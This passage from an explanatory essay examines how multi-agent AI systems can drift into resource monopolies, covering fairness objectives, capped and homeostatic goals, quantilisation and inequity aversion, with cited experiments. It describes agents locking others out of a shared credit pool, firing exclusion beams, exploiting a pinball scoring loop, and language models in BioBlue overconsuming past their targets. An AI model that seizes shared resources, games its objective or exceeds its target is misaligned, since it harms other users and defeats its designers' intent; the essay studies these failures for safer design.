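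where $z_{(1)}$ is the lowest result, $z_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest result gives max-min.

In the 12-unit example, three sets of weights lead to very different divisions:

| Weights (lowest, middle, highest result) | Units to A, B, C | Points for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 12, 0, 0 | 36, 0, 0 |
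| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 4.8, 7.2, 0 | 14.4, 14.4, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 2.2, 3.3, 6.5 | 6.5 each |

The first set of weights favours the worst-off agent and still makes A a monopolist. The second counts the lowest result three times as heavily as the highest, yet leaves C with nothing. While the agents' ranking stays the same, the function is a weighted total, so maximising it sends each unit wherever it adds most to that total until two agents have equal results. Unlike alpha-fairness, the function doesn't make the first point for an agent with nothing especially valuable.

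Kumar and Yeoh list three properties that such functions may be designed to have. The first is impartiality, which means that swapping the agents' names doesn't change the function's value. The second is that the value rises when at least one agent does better and none does worse. The third is that the function favours transfers from better-off agents to worse-off ones, which economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle.

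A function can have all three properties and still favour a monopoly. The Pigou-Dalton principle applies to transfers in which the receiver gains what the giver loses. When a unit moves from A to C, A loses 3 points and C gains 1, so the principle doesn't determine whether the move is an improvement.

### Chance and disagreement

So far each division has been certain. Suppose instead that the three agents draw lots and the winner takes all 12 units. A has a one in three chance of getting 36 points, so its expected result is 12. B's expected result is 8 and C's is 4. These are the same results they get from an equal split of 4 units each.

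A joint objective can treat this lottery in two ways, depending on whether it averages over chance before or after it applies $U_\alpha$:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i U_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[R_i]\big)}_{\text{welfare of expected returns}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i U_\alpha(R_i)\Big]}_{\text{expected welfare}}$$

The welfare of expected returns is the same for the lottery as for equal division, whatever alpha is. Expected welfare averages welfare over the outcomes of the draw, in each of which two of the three agents have nothing. At alpha = 0.5 it is about 16.6 for equal division and 9.6 for the lottery, and at alpha = 1 it is minus infinity for the lottery.

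A designer who maximises the welfare of expected returns may therefore get a system that is fair on average but has a monopolist every time. This is harmless if the agents draw lots again each morning and care only about their results over a year, but it matters if one winner can lock the others out and keep the resource. For a resource that can't be divided, a lottery may still be the fairest method available.

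Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on an objective that lies between the two:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\sum_i U_\alpha\big(\nu + V_i(s_0)\big)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $V_i(s_0)$ is agent *i*'s expected return from there, and $\nu$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The objective reflects inequality when the starting positions decide who wins, but not when a later chance event does, such as which agent happens to reach a narrow entrance first, because the agents' expected returns at the start are then equal.

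Researchers can make the same mistake when they measure results. If they run the lottery many times and average each agent's points before calculating the equality metric, they get 0.78. If they calculate it separately for each run, they get 0.33, the lowest value possible with three agents.

Disagreement about the future can also lead to a monopoly, even if everyone affected agrees to the objective. Suppose two firms jointly own a system that will divide 12 units between them next month. One is 90% sure that demand will rise, the other is 90% sure that it will fall, and each values a unit the same whether demand rises or falls. They could agree to take 6 units each, or they could agree that whichever firm turns out to be right gets all 12. Each firm expects 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 units from the second plan, so both prefer it, and it is certain to make one of them a monopolist.

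Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proved a general version of this in 2017. Suppose several parties with different beliefs set up a joint policy, and no other policy would look better to one of them without looking worse to another. Then the policy has to act as though it gives party *i* the weight

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{what has been observed so far})$$

where $w_i$ is the party's initial weight and $P_i$ is the probability that the party's own beliefs gave to those observations. Influence therefore shifts over time towards whichever party predicted better.

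A logarithm slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the two firms each value their units by the logarithm and start with equal weights, the firm that was right gets 10.8 units and the other gets 1.2. If the same firm is right in two such forecasts before the system divides the stock, the weights are 81 to 1 and that firm gets almost 99%.

The weights shift because each firm expects to win the bet. If the designer evaluates the objective with a single set of probabilities for everyone, the factors are equal and the weights don't change. The firms may dislike this, because each thinks it is giving up a good deal.

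### What agents learn from a joint objective

To train agents on alpha-fairness, Xu and colleagues have each agent adjust its policy according to a weighted sum of everyone's gains. The weight on agent *j* is

$$\frac{1}{(\nu + V_j)^{\alpha}}$$

so an agent that already expects a high return counts for less. At alpha = 1, a gain for an agent that expects 5 apples counts about 20 times as much as the same gain for one that expects 100. At alpha = 0.5 it counts about 4.5 times as much.

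They tested two versions of this method in two games. Harvest is an orchard game much like the one Perolat and colleagues used. In CleanUp, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, so an agent that only picks apples benefits from the others' work. In both games, agents can fire a beam that sends another agent to a random starting point. The researchers compared training with alpha values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 against training on the plain total and against an existing method based on the Nash product.

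In Harvest, the alpha-fair agents seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents trained on the group's total reward, with a lower Gini coefficient. A higher alpha generally made the returns more equal. In CleanUp, the returns also became more equal, but the gain in apples was minimal and the existing Nash-product method seemed to do better. Xu and colleagues report these results as learning curves and describe the differences cautiously, so the experiments indicate the direction of the differences but not their precise size.

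Agents trained on the plain total learned to keep the orchard going until the end of the 500-step Harvest game, as did agents trained with every other method tested. Alpha therefore mainly affected how the agents shared the apples.

How often agents fired the beam depended partly on the learning algorithm. Xu and colleagues trained agents on the plain total with two closely related algorithms. In Harvest, agents trained with the first almost stopped firing, but those trained with the second kept firing, both on the plain total and at alpha = 0.5. In CleanUp, all the groups still fired between 50 and 100 times per game at the end of training. A joint objective doesn't necessarily stop agents from excluding each other, since moving a rival away can sometimes raise the group's score.

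Training became less stable when alpha was above 1. The objective then depends mostly on the worst-performing agents, and if one of them is stuck because it explored badly, the whole group receives an erratic signal. Max-min, the extreme case, may therefore be hard to train on even when its optimum is what the designer wants.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of their method, no update lowers the joint objective and training settles on Nash equilibria of that objective. A Nash equilibrium can be far from the optimum, so the proof does not guarantee a near-optimal result.

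Suppose only one agent can do a job at a time, and one agent always does it while the other never tries. If the first agent steps aside, nobody does the job and the group's score falls. If the second starts trying, it finds the job taken and nothing changes. Neither can improve the score alone, so the monopoly is an equilibrium, even if the objective is the Nash product and taking turns would score far higher. The proof assumes that every agent tries every action at least sometimes. That exploration may help, because the first agent can then discover that the second would do the job if it were free, but it doesn't ensure that they take turns.

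### Fairness training that produced a near-monopoly

*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) tested learning methods in a game much like this one. Four agents compete for one job. An agent can claim the job only when it is vacant, and earns reward while holding it. To share the job, the group has to accept a step in which nobody earns anything.

In their own method, each agent estimates how valuable its possible actions are, and a central program chooses the best combination that the available resources allow. In the version called split optimisation, the agents learn separate estimates for reward and for fairness. The program adds them together so as to maximise

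$$(1-\beta)\times\text{total reward} \;-\; \beta\times\text{variance of the agents' rewards}$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Kumar and Yeoh compared this with two earlier methods that researchers had also designed for fairness. FEN rewards agents for keeping their results close together and learns when each agent should behave fairly or greedily. SOTO trains agents on alpha-fairness or on the generalised Gini function.

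| Method | Total reward | Worst-off agent | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEN | 99.89 | 0 | 1,839.76 |
| SOTO, alpha-fairness | 94.42 | 3.49 | 923.46 |
| SOTO, generalised Gini | 90.92 | 10.62 | 421.93 |
| Split optimisation | 95.81 | 22.21 | 2.54 |

If one of four agents gets 100 and the others get nothing, the variance is 1,875. By this measure, FEN, a method for teaching agents to be fair, produced a result very close to a complete monopoly. Split optimisation reduced the total by about 4% and brought the worst-off agent close to an equal share.

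In a version of the game where the agents also had to move around a grid, SOTO with alpha-fairness had a variance of 0 and a total reward of 0. The four agents were equal because none of them earned anything.

The comparison above shows that a method can aim at fairness and still end in a monopoly, but the methods differ in several components at once, so it doesn't establish that variance is a better objective than alpha-fairness. FEN and SOTO weren't designed for a central program that assigns actions, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them. They also chose the $\beta$ for their own methods by a criterion that rewarded low variance. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) criticises research on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) for presenting whole algorithms without making clear which part does what. It recommends separating the reward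 from the learning method and the other components, so that researchers can vary one at a time.

One difficulty is telling each agent how its action affected the whole group's score. Dividing every change in the score equally among the agents is simple, but it doesn't show who caused the change. Calculating each agent's effect separately can miss the benefit of restraint. Kumar and Yeoh point out in their work on incentives that if a well-off agent leaves a unit of the resource alone, its own payoff stays the same, so a calculation based only on that payoff shows no gain in fairness. The gain appears when a poorer agent takes the unit. They add a correction for this.

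### The same objective, different behaviour

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) derives the reward from a rule written in formal logic. In one experiment, two agents share a single permanent resource on a 4 × 4 grid, and an agent gains one unit of energy each time it reaches the resource. The rule requires that both agents keep getting access to the resource and that their energy levels always differ by less than 10.

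The method turns the rule into a score. For the second requirement, it subtracts the difference in energy from 10, so the score is positive as long as the agents comply. If a requirement must always hold, the method uses the lowest score so far. When a rule has several parts that must all hold, it uses the lowest of their scores, so a large harvest can't compensate for a large gap between the agents, as it could if the method added the two scores.

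Hsu and colleagues trained the agents for 500 games of 100 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. For part of the middle of training, one agent collected noticeably more than the other. After 400 games the gap had almost disappeared, and by the end each agent collected about 40 to 45 units per game, against an ideal of 50.

They also tried four hand-written rewards. Each paid a bonus when either agent got the resource and charged a penalty when the gap was more than 10:

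| Bonus | Penalty | Bonus minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column shows the group's reward per step while one agent keeps the resource to itself, assuming the penalty applies at every step. In three of the four cases, that reward is still positive. Sharing would earn the group more, but agents that have already found a routine with a positive reward may not discover that.

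With the first reward, the agents reached the ideal average but kept a gap between them. The other three narrowed the gap, though they did worse than the rule-based reward at combining equality with a high harvest. The first and third rewards differ only in scale, because 10 and 5 are 2 and 1 multiplied by five. Multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so a designer who checked only the optimum would have expected the same behaviour from both. The difference must come from how the agents learned, or from chance.

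The experiment uses only two agents with full information about the grid, and two such agents are much easier to coordinate than a dozen with partial information. Hsu and colleagues list decentralised control and incomplete observation as problems their method doesn't yet handle.

### How much equality costs

The right weight for fairness varies between environments. Kumar and Yeoh built one in which five agents compete for one resource per step. The first agent's use of it is worth 0.2, the second's 0.4, and so on up to 1.0 for the fifth. As with the 12 units, the total is highest when the fifth agent always gets the resource, which earns 1.0 per step. Taking equal turns earns an average of 0.6.

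The version of split optimisation selected for this environment used a $\beta$ of 0.999, whereas 0.2 was enough in the job game above. The variance in the five-agent environment was only a few thousandths, while the total reward was around 60, so the variance needed an enormous weight to have any influence. The two values of $\beta$ therefore don't show how much more fairness mattered in one environment than in the other. Someone who copied 0.2 from the job game might get an allocator that hardly counted fairness.

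Greater equality also reduces the group's total more in some environments than in others. In one called Matthew, ten agents collect resources that make them larger and faster, so those that are ahead can collect more easily. Some agents also start with an advantage. The selected joint version of the method, which learns a single combined estimate, earned a total of 140, with 3.64 for the worst-off agent. The selected split version earned 23% less in total (108.1), but its worst-off agent got more than twice as much (8.86). The two versions also learn differently, so the change in objective may not account for all of the difference in results.

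This environment is probably closer to the cases where people worry about a monopoly, because early success makes later success easier. Giving more of the resource to the strongest agent improves the group's later result, so a designer has to weight equality heavily in the objective to discourage it.

In all of these environments, Kumar and Yeoh's central program decides which agent may take each resource, so the agents can't take more than it assigns. Xu and colleagues train every agent on the same joint objective. A designer who controls only one agent can't allocate the resources or train the other agents, and if that agent leaves a unit for the worst-off agent, the most aggressive one may take it instead. For language-model agents, the equivalent of this training is an instruction to maximise the group's total, but even an agent that follows it faithfully has a reason to give everything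 to whichever agent uses the resource best.

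## Can an agent's own goal be written so that it stops at enough?

A designer who controls only one agent can't train the others on a joint objective, but can still change how much of the resource that agent has reason to take. A goal is satiable if a finite amount of something satisfies it completely, so that more adds nothing. If an agent needs 20 of the 100 API credits in a daily pool, its designer might try to write its goal so that the other 80 are worth nothing to it.

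Here are four designs, where *x* is the amount the agent gets and *T* is the amount it needs:

| Design | Rule | An extra unit beyond *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Capped goal | $U(x) = \min(x, T)$ | Adds nothing |
| Target with a penalty on both sides | $U(x) = -(x-T)^2$ | Lowers the score |
| Diminishing returns | $U(x) = \ln x$ | Adds a little less than the one before |
| Quantilisation | Pick at random from the best fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour | Depends on what is ordinary |

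Quantilisation leaves the goal as it is and limits how far the agent may depart from ordinary behaviour while pursuing it.

### A capped goal and the value of spares

A cap at 20 credits would work if the agent knew that 20 were enough. But credits are usually just a means to finishing a job, and the designer caps the score for the job instead. For example, a finished report scores 1, an unfinished one scores 0, and extra work never raises the score above 1. An agent with this goal maximises its chance of finishing.

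Suppose 20 credits leave a 10% chance of failure, because some calls time out or return errors, and each spare credit halves that chance.

| Spare credits | Chance of failure | Gain from the last credit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | |
| 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 0.625 |

The gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so if taking spare credits has no downside for the agent, its best plan is to take all 80. An agent that is never quite certain of success always has some use for more. In the Bit Universe, the agent knew exactly how much energy the job required, so it had no use for more once it had flipped every 0.

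An agent stops hoarding only when taking another unit would lose it more points than it gains. If the designer deducts 1 point for every spare credit, the agent takes three and leaves the fourth, which would gain it only 0.625 points. The deduction makes the agent stop, and the cap only ensures that the gains weighed against the deduction are small.

The size of the deduction needed depends on how quickly spares reduce the risk. In some tasks the risk falls more slowly. If the chance of failure with *n* spare credits is 10% divided by *n* + 1, the first spare still halves the risk to 5%, but the second only lowers it to 3.3%.

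| Cost per spare credit | Spares taken if each halves the risk | Spares taken if the risk is 10% / (*n* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 points | 6 | 9 |
| 0.01 points | 9 | 31 |
| 0.001 points | 13 | 99, more than the pool holds |

With a penalty of 0.001 points, the same capped goal gives the agent a reason to take 13 spare credits in one task and to empty the pool in another. So the designer has to know something about how the task fails, as well as how many credits it normally takes.

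The designer could also cap the probability by treating any plan with at least a 95% chance of success as good enough. One spare credit reaches that threshold, but so does taking all 80. Nothing in the goal favours the smaller plan, so the agent's choice depends on which plan it finds first. Even a tiny penalty per credit breaks the tie, because once a plan reaches the threshold, another credit adds no value. In theory this combination works well, but it relies on the agent's estimate of its own chances, and an agent that is too pessimistic will still take more than it needs.

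Caps are most useful when there is enough of the resource for every agent. Four agents that each take 20 credits plus three spare credits use 92 of the 100, and no agent has to wait. If each needs 30, the total is 120, and the caps don't determine which agents get less than they need.

### Penalising too much

Extra credits don't change a capped agent's score. A designer can instead make them lower the score, as in the second row of the first table. With a target of 20 credits, an agent scores 0 for holding 20, −9 for holding 23 and −6,400 for holding 100, so it would turn down free credits once it had 20.

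Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature or water content near a set level. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that AI designers should copy it. His main point is that too much of a good thing, such as food, harms the need it was meant to serve. Meeting one need also doesn't meet another, since eating doesn't cure thirst, so an agent with several targets has to attend to all of them. Because a target has a best value, an agent near it has little to gain from drastic action. Pihlakas expects such agents to be less greedy and therefore easier to share a resource with.

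For goals without a natural upper limit, such as business performance, he recommends diminishing returns. He also wants penalties for leaving a safe range to grow much faster than the deviation, so that a large reward elsewhere can't easily outweigh them.

This prevents hoarding, but a target for what an agent holds doesn't stop it from controlling the source. Suppose the agent draws its 20 credits each morning, except on one day in ten, when the others have already emptied the pool. A day without credits scores −400, so its average is −40. If it changes the password to the account, it can draw exactly 20 every day and score a perfect 0. It never holds more than its target, but the others can now draw credits only if it lets them.

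A target can even strengthen an agent's reason to take control of a shared pool. Suppose competition for the pool leaves the agent with 10 credits on half of all days and 30 on the other half. An agent that wants as many credits as possible gets 20 on average, so a steady 20 would be no better. An agent whose goal is capped at 20 scores 15 on average and would gain 5 from a steady 20. With the squared penalty, the agent scores −100 on average and would gain 100. The 5 and the 100 are in different units and can't be compared, but only these last two goals give the agent a reason to prefer a steady supply. Other users make the supply unpredictable, and the agent can remove that unpredictability by shutting them out.

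The penalty also doesn't determine how the agent gets rid of an excess. If it ends up with 50 credits, it can return 30 to the pool or waste them on pointless calls, and both bring it back to its target. A designer could add a penalty for control or waste, but that would require measuring the effects on the other agents, which a target for the agent's own holdings doesn't include.

Pihlakas accepts that his approach has risks. An agent may do damage by pursuing a badly set target, and someone could manipulate it by pushing one of its variables out of range, which forces it to respond. He also concedes that if other developers don't adopt moderate goals, their unbounded agents might gain power and dominate the moderate ones, which don't seek as much power. This last risk matters most here, because one unbounded agent could still monopolise a pool it shares with several moderate ones.

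### Diminishing returns among unequal agents

With a logarithmic goal, an extra unit is worth about 1/*x* to an agent that already has *x* units. This value shrinks as *x* grows but never reaches zero, so if there is no penalty for taking units, the agent again takes everything. If each unit taken subtracts *c* from the agent's score, the agent stops at 1/*c* units.

Two agents with identical logarithmic goals can still take very different amounts. Suppose each unit taken lowers the first agent's score by 0.01, because it has a fast connection to the pool, and the second agent's by 0.1. The first stops at 100 units and the second at 10, so the first has 91% of the units taken. Under each agent's own logarithm, the value of its next unit depends only on how many it already has, whereas a concave joint objective weighs one agent's gain against another's.

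Small differences can matter even more if agents can invest what they save. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differed in patience, society would end up divided into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying all they could want and the rest living at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker built a model in 1980 in which a version of this holds. Its main assumptions are:

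- Households live forever, and each maximises $\sum_t \beta_i^t\, u_i(c_t)$, where $c_t$ is its consumption in period *t* and $u_i$ has diminishing returns.
- The discount factor $\beta_i$, which measures patience, differs between households and never changes.
- Every household earns a wage and can save by owning capital, which firms rent in a competitive market. Extra capital raises output by less and less.
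- Everyone foresees future prices correctly, and nothing is uncertain.
- Nobody can borrow against future wages.

Consider a steady state, in which each household consumes the same amount in every period. If a household consumes one unit less today, it loses $u_i'(c)$, the value of its last unit of consumption. It gets back $1 + r$ units in the next period, where *r* is the return on capital. Saving is worthwhile if

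$$\beta_i (1+r)\, u_i'(c) > u_i'(c)$$

The term $u_i'(c)$ cancels from both sides, so whether the household wants to save more depends only on its patience and the return on saving, not on the diminishing returns in its goal.

Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.96 and another has 0.95. The first wants to save as long as capital returns more than about 4.2%, while the second needs about 5.3%. As the first household saves, capital becomes more plentiful and the return falls. A steady state requires a return of 4.2%, and at that rate the second household prefers to spend its capital, so it eventually owns none and lives on its wages. With any number of households, the single most patient one ends up owning all the capital.

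Every household in Becker's model has a goal with diminishing returns, and none takes anything by force or keeps anyone out. Ownership still ends up as concentrated as it can be. The less patient households keep their wages, but if they could borrow against them, repayments would eventually take nearly everything they earned.

Capital in this model is private property, so the result applies best to agents that can buy, sell and reinvest claims on a stock, such as rights to computing time. A learning agent's discount $\gamma$ plays the same role as $\beta_i$, and designers often choose it for reasons unrelated to sharing. The assumptions are strong, though. Becker's result describes a steady state, and later work on the model found cases in which the economy cycles instead of settling. Uncertainty would probably spread ownership somewhat, because even an impatient household wants savings for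 bad times. The same motive led one agent to hoard in the example of spare credits.

### Can agents learn a goal with a target?

Pihlakas built nine small grid worlds to test whether existing agents can handle such goals. He first published them in 2024 and has since revised them. An agent moves around an area of 5 × 5 squares looking for food and, in some worlds, drink, gold and silver. In some worlds it loses points for having too little food and for having too much.

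He trained agents with three standard learning algorithms for about a million steps, each with several kinds of neural network, and repeated this 100 times. For comparison, he tested random movement, a set of hand-written rules and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average scores in five of the worlds, on maps that changed from game to game. For each world, it shows the best learning agent.

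| World | Random | Best learning agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each with a target | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| One food tile for two agents | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

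The best learning agents did as well as the hand-written rules when more food was always better, but no better than random movement when food had a target. The rules reached a positive score, so the target was attainable and the agents failed to learn it. But the averages don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little.

In the world where food regrows, random movement scored higher than everything else. Pihlakas explains that an agent moving at random takes a while to find the first food, and meanwhile food spreads across the map. The hand-written rules included almost no provision for sustainability, and only one of the learning agents scored lower than they did.

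Some of the trouble came from the changing maps. When training and testing used the same map, the best learning agent improved from −81.79 to −3.64 in the sharing world, but only from −90.68 to −72.91 in the world with a food target. Results also varied between training runs. Pihlakas saw one algorithm do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, and such failures are easy to miss in an average. GPT-4o-mini had only one trial per world, so its scores are much less certain.

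The sharing world is the only one of the nine built to test whether agents share, and it has no penalty for eating too much. Two agents use a single food tile that never runs out, but only one can eat at a time. Each loses points for hunger and gains points when the other eats. A good score depends partly on this reward for sharing, which is a different kind of objective from a target. These results therefore can't show whether a target makes an agent leave food for others.

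### Language models that lost track of the target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku simple choices in text, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At each step the model received the current state and its reward, and output how much to consume. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

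Both models mostly succeeded in keeping one variable near a target despite random disturbances, but they had trouble with two. The two variables were independent, each with a target of 100, so the model never had to give up one for the other. In another task, the model divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, which rewards a roughly even split.

| Model and task | Goal A after 100 steps | Goal B after 100 steps |
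|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | 3 above target | 10,978 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | 5 above target | 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | 3 above target | 131 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, even split | 1,076 in total | 154 in total |
| GPT-4o mini, even split, with a hint to balance | 125 in total | 1,105 in total |

In the first run, GPT-4o mini added 5 units to B at step 8, when B was already close to its target. From step 31 it increased the amount by 5 at almost every step and reached 325 by step 99. It kept A within a few units of its target the whole time. If it had stopped following the task, it would probably have lost control of both A and B.

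The second run went well for about 40 steps before B began to climb. In the fourth run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but by step 11 it was giving all ten units to A, and it did so until the end. If returns are logarithmic, an extra unit of B would have been worth seven times as much as one of A by then. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two goals helped, but the last row shows that it wasn't always enough.

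In a separate task, models harvested a stock that regrows. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed regrowth. Neither used up the stock.

These runs were chosen because they went wrong. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and their aim was to describe the failures, not to rank the models. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some runs went well to the end, but that a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover. They also explain that averages would mislead, because if one run neglects A and another neglects B, the average looks balanced.

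They suggest that the models may be copying the pattern of their own recent answers or falling back on a habit of maximising, or that training may have added up rewards in a way that made neglecting one goal acceptable. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations. The conversations still fit within the models' context windows, so forgotten instructions are not an obvious explanation.

The tests have no second agent, so they can't show a monopoly. But an agent that consumes 325 units a step towards a goal it has already met would exhaust most shared pools. It kept consuming even though stopping would have served its written goal better, and the reward it saw at each step indicated that it was doing worse.

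### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Quantilisation doesn't require the designer to know how much is enough. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its goal leaves out something people care about, so the best-scoring plan may be terrible in that respect.

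A quantiliser starts from a record of ordinary behaviour. It ranks the actions in the record by how well they score on the written goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, with common actions more likely than rare ones. With *q* = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour. As *q* approaches zero, it picks the best action in the record.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this safer. If $D(a)$ is the probability of action *a* in ordinary behaviour and $Q_q(a)$ is its probability under the quantiliser, then

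$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If ordinary behaviour causes an average harm of *k* that the written goal doesn't count, a quantiliser that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of that behaviour causes an average harm of at most *k*/*q*. Suppose that in a record of 1,000 working days, an agent locked the others out of the pool on one day. A quantiliser that uses the best 10% of days will do the same at most 1% of the time. If it uses the best 1% of days, the limit rises to 10%. If it uses only the best day, the limit is 100%, and it will certainly repeat the lockout if the lockout made that day the most productive.

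The limit applies only to a single choice of a whole plan. If twelve agents each choose a plan independently and each has a 1% chance of locking the others out, the chance that at least one does so is about 11%. If an agent quantilises each step separately, the limits multiply, so with *q* = 0.5 over ten steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,024 times as likely as in the record.

Carey also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how good the uncounted effects can be. Otherwise, good and bad effects might cancel out across the whole record while the best tenth contains only bad ones. For example, an agent that returns unused credits on quiet days and takes other agents' credits on busy days may look harmless on average, even if the busy days are its most productive. If uncounted effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

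He tested the method on three games in which the written goal differed from the real one. In a pinball game, for example, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the written goal exploited such differences in all three games, and did worse on the real goal than quantilisers. A quantiliser using the best 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation in a game where a one-legged figure has to hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one in which the guarantee applied.

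A quantiliser's randomness helps protect a shared resource only if the ordinary behaviour in its record is already fairly considerate. In the orchard that Perolat and colleagues studied, agents at the end of training did best by using the beam to shut each other out, so a record of their behaviour would be full of exclusion. If 30% of the plans in a record involve exclusion, all of the best 10% could be among them, and a quantiliser that uses that 10% offers no protection. Replacing the record with a neutral list of all possible actions doesn't help either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines various decision-makers for a tendency to seek power, including quantilisers that treat every option as equally likely.

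*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where such a trustworthy record would come from and how a designer would choose an acceptable level of risk. A smaller *q* tends to improve performance and may seem harmless until the agent suddenly fails, so a designer is constantly tempted to lower it. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build other quantilisers, so if it can delegate part of its work to a new agent, that agent may be an ordinary maximiser drawing on the same pool.

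## Can an agent be rewarded for what it leaves to others?

A cap or a target limits how much of the resource an agent wants, but neither measures whether other agents can still reach it. An other-regarding term does, because it is a part of the agent's reward that depends on what other agents get or can still do. A designer who can't measure that can instead penalise the agent for gaining power, in the hope that the others then keep theirs.

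To compare these designs, suppose that agents A and B share a well that gives ten buckets a day. While the well is open, each can draw up to five. A can also put a lock on it and then do one of two things:

- In a lockout, A takes all ten buckets and B gets none.
- As a gatekeeper, A keeps five buckets and hands B the other five every day. B gets as much as before but now depends on A.

With a selfish reward, A prefers the lockout, which doubles its daily supply.

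### Envy and guilt

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal results:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i S_i - \beta_i L_i, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} \frac{r_j - r_i}{N-1}, \qquad L_i = \sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} \frac{r_i - r_j}{N-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is agent *i*'s own reward, $S_i$ is how far agent *i* is behind the agents that got more, and $L_i$ is how far it is ahead of those that got less. $S_i$ and $L_i$ are averages over all *N* − 1 other agents.

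The weight $\alpha_i$ (unrelated to the alpha in alpha-fairness) sets how heavily agent *i* is penalised for earning less than the others, and $\beta_i$ sets how heavily it is penalised for earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, liken the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt.

A scores 10 − 10β if it locks B out and 5 if it leaves the well open, so any guilt weight β above 0.5 prevents the lockout. Larger groups need a higher guilt weight because the formula averages over the others. If everyone starts level and A takes a bucket from one neighbour, A gains 1 and its penalty rises by β × *N*/(*N* − 1). To deter this, the guilt weight has to exceed 0.8 in a group of five and about 0.92 in a group of twelve.

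Gatekeeping carries no penalty at any weight, since both agents still get five buckets.

B's envy can protect the well only through how B responds to being locked out. Suppose B has an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, and can fine A 50 buckets by giving up 1 of its own. Once locked out, B scores −50 if it does nothing and about −3 if it fines A, so it has a strong reason to fine A even though it gets no water. A selfish A that expects the fine will leave the well open. This deterrent fails if the lock also stops B from fining A.

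Envy can also make an agent destroy a resource when another agent gets more of it. If A draws six buckets and B draws four, B scores 4 − 5 × 2 = −6. B would rather the well ran dry, because it would then score 0.

Hughes and colleagues tested both weights with groups of five learning agents in versions of Harvest and CleanUp. Agents could fine each other, on the same terms as at the well, but could not remove each other from play.

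| | CleanUp | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | All five guilty: two of them regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected far more | All five guilty: a small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | A large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In CleanUp, a guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. In Harvest, it would have to stop harvesting at the right moment, and its penalty fluctuates too much with the positions of the apples for it to learn when. Agents learn this better from an envious agent's fines, because the fines hit over-harvesters while they are over-harvesting. But the fines destroyed a large part of the group's reward.

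Hughes and colleagues suggest that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because inequality appears long before the apples run out. The benefit disappeared when they delayed the extra reward signal, which fits this explanation. Their Harvest results cover total return, apples eaten and sustainability. None of these measures would reveal a monopoly, so the results are evidence about depletion rather than monopoly.

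Two of their smaller games resemble the well more closely. In one, all the apples start in one agent's room, and that agent can press a button that sends the uneaten ones to its neighbour. Selfish agents never pressed it, but guilty agents did, even though pressing it could only reduce their own harvest. In the other game, an agent with half as many apples as its neighbour can press a button that removes the neighbour's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, which gained them no apples.

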